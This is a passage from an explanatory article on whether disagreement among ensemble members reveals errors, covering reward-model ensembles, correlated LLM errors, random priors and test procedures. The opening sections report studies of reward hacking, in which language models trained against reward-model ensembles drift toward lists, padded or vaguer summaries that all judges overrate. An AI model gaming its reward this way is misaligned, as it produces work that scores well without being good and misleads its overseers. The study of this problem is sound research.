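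In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models against the average score of five reward models and looked for habits that this score had reinforced. During training, the share of a helpful assistant's responses that were lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. In one summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded consistency with the source document, they became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong.

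Length is the easiest case to explain. People preferred slightly longer summaries, and every reward model learned this. Suppose the training summaries have 20 to 40 words and the labelled quality rises by 0.1 per word. Members that extend this trend will all score an 80-word summary 4 points higher than a 40-word one, even if people would not prefer it. The members agree because the training data determines the slope, and they still agree far outside that data, as the two-weight linear models did at the query (10, 0).

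The lists are harder to explain. They were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels didn't favour them in any obvious way. The members also didn't all favour lists equally. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against single reward models, the share of lists reached about 50% with three of the five. An average can evidently inherit a misleading preference from most of its members. The members would then disagree to some extent, but averaging doesn't use that disagreement.

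### Wrong labels

If a label is wrong, every ensemble member that uses it is trained on the same error, and linear or very wide networks will agree on the wrong answer as closely as they would on a correct one.

How much harm this does depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, used it to label pairs of responses, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same labels. Disagreement among the five about the language model's responses started out much higher than with clean labels, so the random errors did show up as disagreement. Using an ensemble instead of a single reward model to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses improved the true score by up to about 75%, compared with 30% for clean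 labels.

The experiment with random flips tests an easier case than systematic error, because random errors mostly cancel. If 95% of people would prefer response A to B, flipping a quarter of the labels lowers A's apparent share to 72.5%, which is still a majority. But if labellers consistently choose the more confident of two answers when the cautious one is correct, most labels for such pairs are wrong, and a well-trained ensemble will agree on the wrong order.

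For critics, a shared target acts as a label, and its errors are systematic because they come from the critics' own earlier estimates.

### The same pretraining

Most reward models are language models pretrained on a huge body of text and then briefly fine-tuned on human preferences. The five members of Coste and colleagues' ensemble all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer, which produces the score.

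To test how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The versions of each size differed in their initial weights and in the sample of text they were trained on. Fine-tuning each version with five random seeds gave 25 reward models of each size for every task. The 25 models in each set were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

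The differences appeared when one reward model was used to select the highest-scoring response from a set. Models that shared its pretraining also tended to overrate that response, while models with different pretraining scored it much lower. More than half the time, two models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different responses out of 16. The gap between same and different pretraining persisted at all three sizes.

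They then used the largest reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, and measured how often it beat a summary from the original language model:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90% |

Varying the fine-tuning seed gained 2 points, and varying the pretraining as well gained almost 3 more. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could share some of the members' errors. Ensembles still beat single models when the judge was a language model not trained on this data, but this second judge detected more reward hacking than the first. The ensembles whose members had different pretraining also produced the lists and overlong summaries described above.

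Coste and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion. When they ranked responses by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for variance, they saw no reward hacking even in the best of 12,500 responses. When they trained the language model with these rules, they needed only a small additional penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent reward hacking. The source of the preference labels may help explain why the two studies differ. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the same reward model that measured success, so the only errors were random flips, with no systematic human errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences.

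Later work has mostly confirmed that some variety among members helps but isn't enough. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members that each had their own small set of added weights resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in a final linear layer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that ensembles can't eliminate reward hacking without further information about unfamiliar responses. Disagreement among reward models is also a doubtful guide to what people should label next. Afrin and Shihab recount that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing at random, and suspected that the members' common pretraining was the reason.

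### Why optimisation finds the shared errors

A shared error on one response in a thousand would hardly matter if a system met its inputs at random. But an optimiser looks for high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the judges overrate it. Suppose four reward models score three responses:

| Response | True quality | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
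| A | 6 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 14, 5, 4, 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 7 |

The reward model that gives B a 14 would choose B on its own. Between A and B, the average also narrowly favours B, but the lowest score correctly favours A. Taking the lowest score works here because B's overrating comes mainly from one model. Every rule fails on response C because all four models overrate it by 5 to 7 points. They disagree about C exactly as much as about A, so subtracting the standard deviation doesn't change how the two compare.

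The more candidates there are, the likelier it is that one resembles C. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for a broad class of errors, choosing the best of K responses overrates the winner on average by at most

√(2v ln K)

where v is the error variance of the ensemble's average score and any constant offset is left out. The following exact averages are for equally good responses and normal errors, with a variance of 1 for each judge and a correlation of 0.75 between judges:

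| Judges | Best of 32 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 2.92 |
| Unlimited | 1.79 | 2.81 |

An unlimited panel removes only 13% of the overrating, and searching through 1,000 responses instead of 32 adds back more than that. The judges disagree no more about the winner than about any other response. With normally distributed errors like these, the judges' differences from the average are independent of the average, so choosing a response for its high average doesn't change the expected disagreement.

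Real optimisation tends to raise disagreement because it leads to unfamiliar responses. When Coste and colleagues trained a language model to maximise the average score of five reward models, the variance between them rose to roughly 2.5 to 3 times its initial level. With partly wrong labels and a penalty on variance, it rose by only about 20%. The penalty steers the search away from responses like B but not from responses like C, which become the easiest remaining way to get a high score without a good response.

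Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges on school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and 44 of the problems received at least one correct answer. Choosing by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 9 for the best single judge. Using the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting the judges by their error correlations all worked about as well as the plain average. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges chose slightly better than one, but they reduced the overrating more clearly than they improved the choice.

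In a separate test, four judges were estimated to be worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because the errors were measured against another learned judge. If that judge is wrong about a response, all four appear to be wrong by the same amount, as if they shared an error.

An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value searches in the same way. Shared errors are especially dangerous when the agent learns from a fixed dataset, because it can't try an overrated action and correct its estimate.

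### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they picked at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a second set of questions with more options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

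The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even after allowing for company, architecture and size. Some nominally different products were also almost identical. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

The comparison with chance exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models that had learned separately would often choose the same one. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong, which could explain part of the greater similarity among them.

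More recent measurements are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent and each model had been right 70% of the time, a majority vote would have been right on 95%.

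*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of the correlation probably comes from chance in the events, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. This aleatoric part would remain even if the models had nothing in common.

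Even accurate correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the whole ensemble is wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Chen that makes this point about combinations of language models.

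### How much does variety remove?

Making ensemble members less similar, by varying their architectures or data, turns some of their shared error into disagreement. When each member uses a different architecture, the mistakes characteristic of any one architecture are no longer common to all members, so averaging can reduce them and disagreement can reveal them. But changing the architecture does not address errors that come from the data or the labels.

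On Kim and colleagues' set with 349 models, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement on wrong answers, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, 27 points above chance. Choosing models with different developers and architectures would therefore remove roughly a third of the agreement above chance. Varying the pretraining had a similarly limited effect on Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, because they still learned from the same kind of text and the same human preferences.

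*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI models trained on the same reconstruction of past weather with five conventional models that use physical equations and were not trained on it. The AI models had quite different designs, and one was built around a conventional physics simulation. With each model's long-term average subtracted, the variance between models in monthly land temperature was 0.73 squared degrees for the AI models and 2.18 for the conventional ones.

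The AI models' closer agreement was partly justified. Their average temperatures were within 0.2 degrees of the reconstruction, while one conventional model was 2.8 degrees too warm. The conventional ensemble's temperature range was also too wide, by more than the AI ensemble's was too narrow. Models that have learned the same record well would be expected to disagree less.

But learning from the same record also gave them shared weaknesses. Landsberg and colleagues cite several studies in which AI climate models underestimated the warming so far. When researchers made the sea surface 2 degrees warmer than in the training data, the models generally responded too weakly and failed to reproduce how land warms faster than sea. The variance between them did rise, to 1.42, so disagreement gave some warning. But this rise may depend heavily on a single model, since the estimate ranged from 0.78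 to 1.70 depending on which months and models the calculation included.

Whether critics share an error depends more on their training experience and targets than on their design. Ten critics with different architectures will still agree on a wrong value if they share a wrong target. Independent targets don't help either if all ten critics overestimate the next state's value by the same amount.

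## Making disagreement more informative and testing it

Ensemble members can share a wrong answer because they all fall back on the same default where data is missing, or because the training data leads them all to the same mistake. Most methods for improving disagreement address only the first cause, by keeping the members' answers different where data is missing. Finding mistakes that come from the data requires comparing the members' answers with the truth.

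### Adding a fixed random function

Osband and colleagues keep members apart with randomised prior functions. They build each member in five steps:

1. Give a network f random starting weights.
2. Make a separate version of the data for it, by adding noise to the labels or by resampling.
3. Draw a second random network p, whose weights never change.
4. Train f so that the sum f + p fits the data.
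5. Use f + p as the member's output.

For a critic, the sum appears both in the estimate and in the target, so training reduces the square of

r + γ max (f_old + p)(s′, a′) − (f + p)(s, a)

where f_old is a slightly older copy of f and the maximum is over the next actions. Each critic has its own target and a 50% chance of receiving each recorded step.

The random function matters most when an agent has not yet found any reward. If every observed reward is zero, a critic that outputs zero everywhere fits the data perfectly, since its targets are all 0 + γ × 0. Resampling doesn't help, because every resample contains only zero rewards. Networks that learn to predict zero in the visited states may well predict zero in the unvisited ones too, and then the critics don't disagree anywhere, so their variance gives the agent no reason to explore.

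With a prior function, f has to learn −p in the visited states, but it is unlikely to cancel p exactly in the unvisited ones. Some critics will therefore overrate an unvisited state. The agent follows one critic at a time, so it eventually follows one of these and visits the state. Valuing a state by its highest-rated action makes overestimates more likely, because it favours overrated actions. These overestimates drive exploration here, but they are dangerous when an agent learns from a fixed dataset.

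Osband and colleagues tested this on a grid with N rows, in which the agent drops one row per move and steps left or right. Each step right reduces the reward by 0.01/N, and the agent gets the final reward of 1 only if every step is to the right. Random play takes on the order of 2ᴺ attempts to find it. They gave ensembles of 20 critics up to 500,000 attempts on grids of up to 60 rows. Ensembles without priors did much better than agents that explored by taking occasional random actions, but only ensembles with additive priors could solve the large grids. Their learning time grew roughly as N³, so doubling the number of rows made learning take about eight times as long.

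A penalty that pulled each critic's weights back towards their random starting values gave little or no benefit at any strength, although in linear models this penalty is equivalent to an additive prior. Osband and colleagues suggest that a network has so many weights that constraining them is a poor way to control its output. Starting weights also affect how well a network trains, and using a separate function as the prior means they can be chosen to help training.

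They found similar benefits on harder tasks. In one, a cart had to swing up a hanging pole, with a penalty for every movement and a reward only when the pole was upright and centred. The ensemble with priors learned to do it, and no other method they tried earned a positive total reward. Priors also made a large difference in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, although that result comes from three seeds.

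### How large should the random function be?

Engineers have to choose the prior function's scale, and exploration depends on it. Suppose a familiar action is worth 1, and the critics' estimates for an untried action are independent, with mean 0 and a standard deviation set by the prior. The table shows how often critics would prefer the untried action:

| Standard deviation | One critic prefers it | At least one of 20 prefers it |
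|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 97% |
| 10 | 46% | almost 100% |

At a scale of 0.3, the agent will probably never try the action. At 10, nearly half the critics prefer any untried action, so the agent spends much of its time on unpromising actions. A scale of 1 works well here only because it matches the size of the rewards.

In practice, the prior's scale may not need to be chosen very precisely. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that it affected results on classification problems, but that results varied little within a suitable range.

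*The Neural Testbed* (2021), which introduces a set of synthetic classification problems, found that random priors were crucial for improving an ensemble's joint predictions of several labels. But it drew the prior functions from the same random process that generated the problems. This is the most favourable case for random priors, and an engineer with a real problem can't reproduce it because they don't know what process produced the problem.

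Sometimes a prior function isn't needed. In a simple regression problem in *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020), ordinary ensembles of sufficiently large networks disagreed strongly outside the training data, as did ensembles with random priors.

*PEBL* (Smit, Ponnambalam and colleagues, 2021) used random priors for caution instead of exploration. Its agent learned from fixed records and took the critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. In a large maze, the agent scored 129.5, while the three comparison methods scored 6.2 or less. On simulated-robot data from a mediocre policy, it scored 61.5, against 55.1 for the best earlier method. But on data from an expert, it scored 3.6, while copying the expert's actions scored 107.0.

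Smit and colleagues suspect that their uncertainty estimates were not good enough for such narrow data. Their use of one shared target may also have contributed, because it stops disagreement about later states from reaching earlier ones. They used it because subtracting the penalty from each critic's own target made training unstable. In the large maze, the automatically tuned penalty settled at 12.5 standard deviations, which suggests that the critics' spread was much too small.

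Prior functions can prevent a shared error that comes from a common default, such as predicting zero for every unvisited state, but they can't reveal an error in the training targets. Suppose the target is 10, the true value is 6, and two critics' prior functions output 3 and −2. Their trainable parts will learn 7 and 12 to make up the difference, so both critics will output 10.

### Giving each member a different favourite class

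The conflictual loss of Fellaji and colleagues makes classifiers disagree by training them on slightly different labels. An ensemble for ten classes has ten members, and each favours one class. The member that favours class c minimises

−Σ [log P(y | x) + λ log P(c | x)]

where y is the correct label for x. The weight λ is 0.05, which has the same effect as adding one invented example of class c for every 20 real examples. With few real examples, these small preferences are enough to make the members disagree.

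The table compares ordinary and conflictual ensembles, with results averaged over all training-set sizes and network widths that Fellaji and colleagues tested. The detection score is the chance that disagreement is higher on an unfamiliar image than on a familiar one.

| Dataset | More data lowered disagreement: ordinary | Conflictual | Detection of unfamiliar images: ordinary | Conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
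| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 88.3% | 86.2% |
| SVHN | 88% | 97% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42% | 98% | 69.1% | 74.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the conflictual loss nearly eliminated failures on the shrinkage test and improved detection of unfamiliar images by 5 points. On MNIST, where ordinary ensembles already passed the test every time, detection got slightly worse. Accuracy was about the same or slightly higher on all three datasets. The ensemble's ranking of its own errors worsened most on SVHN, where the score fell from 82.6% to 78.2%.

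The new loss also creates disagreement that more data cannot remove. Suppose every image of some kind belongs to class 1, and the networks minimise their losses exactly. The member that favours class 1 gives it a probability of 100%. Each of the others gives class 1 a probability of 20/21, or 95.2%, and its own favoured class 4.8%. The mutual information is then about 0.1 nats. This disagreement persists because the invented examples increase in proportion to the real ones, whereas a Bayesian prior loses influence as real examples accumulate.

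This helps explain why average disagreement on MNIST was 0.245 with the conflictual loss and 0.014 without it. The higher disagreement doesn't mean that the networks had learned less.

The conflictual loss can't reveal wrong labels either, because every member still trains on them.

### Training members to differ away from the data

Another approach rewards members for disagreeing on inputs unlike the training data. An and colleagues' penalty on critics' slopes does something similar for unfamiliar actions. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to satellite images. It uses "spiking" networks, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. To save computation, five small output layers, or heads, share one large network whose weights no longer change. Heads trained in the usual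 way on the same features and labels tend to give nearly the same predictions.

Their method needs unfamiliar images to disagree about, and it makes them by blurring the training images. Anumasa and colleagues chose blur after comparing several kinds of distortion on five separately trained networks. Strong blur raised the networks' mutual information from 0.023 to 0.288 while preserving the rough layout of the scene. During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The loss is

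error on clean images − 0.3 × disagreement on blurred images

so the heads learn the correct labels for clean images and different answers for blurred ones.

The next test measured how well mutual information picked out images from other collections. Three shared networks, each with five heads, scored 96.0% on one collection, compared with 93.3% for the same design without the disagreement term and 95.2% for five complete networks. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. The design used about 38% fewer weights than the five complete networks.

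The benefit was less consistent at a fixed threshold. Anumasa and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then tested it on images whose classes overlapped with the familiar ones. With one of their two architectures, the new method wrongly accepted 39.5% of these images, compared with 36.0% without the disagreement term and 31.2% for the five complete networks. A method can therefore rank images slightly better overall but perform worse at the threshold an engineer would use.

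Training for disagreement may expose a shared error on inputs that resemble the blurred images, because the heads no longer give them the same answer. It does not affect errors on clean images, where all the heads still learn the same labels. The amount of disagreement also depends on the weight of 0.3 and the choice of blur, so it needs checking against actual errors.

### Predicting a random network

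Random network distillation replaces the ensemble with a single trained network. A fixed random network g assigns a number to every input, and a second network u is trained to reproduce those numbers on the training data. On inputs unlike the training data, u's predictions are usually wrong, so the squared error (u − g)² measures how unfamiliar an input is.

This measure looks only at the current input. An agent might be in a familiar state and about to take a familiar action, but be heading for somewhere it has never been. Zanger and colleagues designed universal value-function uncertainties (2025) to include what lies ahead. They train u like a critic, with an invented reward:

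g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

With this reward, the correct value of every state and action is g itself. If the data covers everything the policy will do, u can recover g and the error disappears. Where the policy goes outside the data, u never learns the correct value, and the error spreads through u's targets to earlier states and actions.

For example, suppose an agent passes through states 1, 2 and 3, the discount is 0.9, and g is 2, −1 and 3 for the actions it will take. The data covers the first two actions but not the third. The invented rewards for the first two steps are 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 and −1 − 2.7 = −3.7. If the untrained output of u in state 3 happens to be 1, training gives −3.7 + 0.9 × 1 = −2.8 in state 2 and 2.9 − 0.9 × 2.8 = 0.38 in state 1:

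| State | g | u | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 1.62 |
| 2 | −1 | −2.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The error of 2 propagates backward and shrinks by 10% per step, as disagreement does among critics with independent targets. Ordinary random network distillation would show no error in states 1 and 2, because the data covers them.

Zanger and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks, the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of critics trained on the same data. One output gives only a noisy estimate of this variance, so they can attach many outputs to the same network, each with its own random target, and average the squared errors. The proof may not hold exactly for networks of ordinary width, but this is the method that matched 35 separate critics in the test with coloured doors, using far less computation.

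The equivalence also means that the method has the same blind spot as an ensemble. Its training doesn't use the real rewards, so if every recorded reward had the wrong sign, the critics' values would all be wrong but the measured uncertainty would stay the same. Both single-network methods can detect missing data, but not errors in the data.

### A test procedure

None of these methods guarantees that low disagreement means small errors. The following test checks this for a particular ensemble and task:

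1. Withhold a region that matters in practice, such as one type of car or one part of a maze, and keep its correct answers for testing. Set aside some familiar inputs too.
2. Train ensembles on nested datasets, each containing all of the one before. First add data only from outside the withheld region, then add a little from inside it. Keep the training recipe the same, and repeat each step with several ensembles.
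3. At each step, compare disagreement with error, both for individual inputs and on average. For critics, hold the policy fixed and estimate the true values by averaging simulated returns.
4. Count the cases in which the members agree and are wrong.
5. Repeat the comparison on data from other conditions, such as another city or season.
6. Adjust the size of the spread on one part of the held-out data, then check it on another part.

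Keeping the recipe fixed matters because changes to the learning rate or weight decay can reduce disagreement without any learning. Withholding a region makes the results of the second step informative, because familiar data should reduce disagreement there only if it also improves the predictions. Four outcomes are possible:

| Disagreement in the withheld region | Error there | Likely explanation |
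|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The familiar data helps there too |
| Falls | Stays high | The members are converging on a shared error |
| Stays high | Falls | The ensemble is more cautious than it needs to be |
| Stays high | Stays high | The region needs data of its own |

In the last case, adding data from the region should reduce both disagreement and error. If only disagreement falls, the new labels may be wrong, or the networks may be unable to represent the true relation.

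Counting wrong agreement is the most direct check for shared errors. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, measured how often two networks give the same wrong label, and how often they give different wrong labels. They compared networks from different random starts with networks from a single low region of the error surface. The results for one architecture on CIFAR-10 were:

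| Networks | Same wrong label | Different wrong labels | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one low region | 19.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |
| From different starts | 10.5% | 8.1% | 78.2% |

Different starts nearly halved the rate of wrong agreement, but when two of these networks were both wrong, they still gave the same label 56% of the time. For critics and other models that output numbers, counting wrong agreements requires a maximum spread and a minimum error. With limits of 0.5 and 2, the five trained critics would count as a wrong agreement, because their spread was 0.14 and their error was 4.

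Recalibration can correct the average size of the spread, but the correction may not carry over to new conditions. For the simulated cars discussed earlier, pressure bands scaled correctly for the familiar body style would have been about 18% too narrow for the unfamiliar one.

### Young's falsification test

If disagreement stays high as data is added, it would help to know whether more data from the same source could ever reduce it. Young offers a statistical test of the hypothesis that it can't, because the source contains no information about what determines the answer. Under that hypothesis, true epistemic uncertainty can't fall on average as the dataset grows, so a clear fall refutes it.

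The test draws many random datasets of a small size and many of a larger one, calculates the epistemic uncertainty for each, and compares the two averages. With M possible explanations of the data and m datasets of each size, it rejects the hypothesis if the average falls by more than

2 ln M × √(ln(2/α) / 2m)

where α is the accepted risk of a false rejection. For two explanations, 8,000 datasets and a 5% risk, the required fall is 0.021 nats.

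Young tried the test on two problems with known answers, comparing datasets of 2 and 24 points. On the problem where the source could not help, the test rejected the hypothesis in none of ten runs. On the problem where the source could help, uncertainty fell by about 0.036 nats and the test rejected the hypothesis in all ten. However, the test needs many datasets, because with 800 of each size it would have required a fall of 0.067 nats and missed the same improvement.

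A failure to reject doesn't prove the source is useless, because uncertainty may be falling too slowly to detect. The calculation also requires a list of possible explanations and their probabilities, which is available for synthetic problems but rarely for real ones. Replacing the exact uncertainty with ensemble disagreement would invalidate the test, since disagreement can fall while the true uncertainty stays the same. For most real ensembles, adding a few labelled examples from the withheld region is a more practical way to find out what data is needed.

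### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an ensemble classifies 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A person can review 100 cases, so the system flags the 100 with the most disagreement, and 60 of them are wrong. That leaves 40 errors among the other 900 cases, or 4.4%. Flagging cases at random would have caught about 10 errors and left an error rate of about 10% among the other 900.

The system then moves to a new city, where the ensemble gets 300 of 1,000 cases wrong. The 100 flagged cases now include 70 errors, which leaves 230 among the other 900:

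| | Familiar cases | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 100 | 300 |
| Errors among the 100 flagged | 60 | 70 |
| Share of all errors caught | 60% | 23% |
| Error rate in the other 900 | 4.4% | 25.6% |

The error rate among unreviewed cases is almost six times as high as before, but a reviewer who saw only the flagged cases might think the system had improved, because 70% of its warnings were justified, up from 60%. The error rate rose partly because only 100 cases could be reviewed. Even a perfect ranking would have left 200 errors among the unreviewed cases, a rate of 22.2%, and would have needed 268 reviews to bring the rate back down to 4.4%.

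Counting the cases where all members give the same wrong answer shows whether more reviews would help. Suppose the members disagree on 300 of 1,000 new cases and share a wrong answer on 160 of the other 700. Reviewing all 300 would triple the work and still leave an error rate of 22.9% among the 700 unreviewed cases. Multiplying the disagreement scores by a constant would not change this, because the 160 shared errors all have a score of zero. To find them, the reviewer would also have to check a random sample of the cases on which the members agree.
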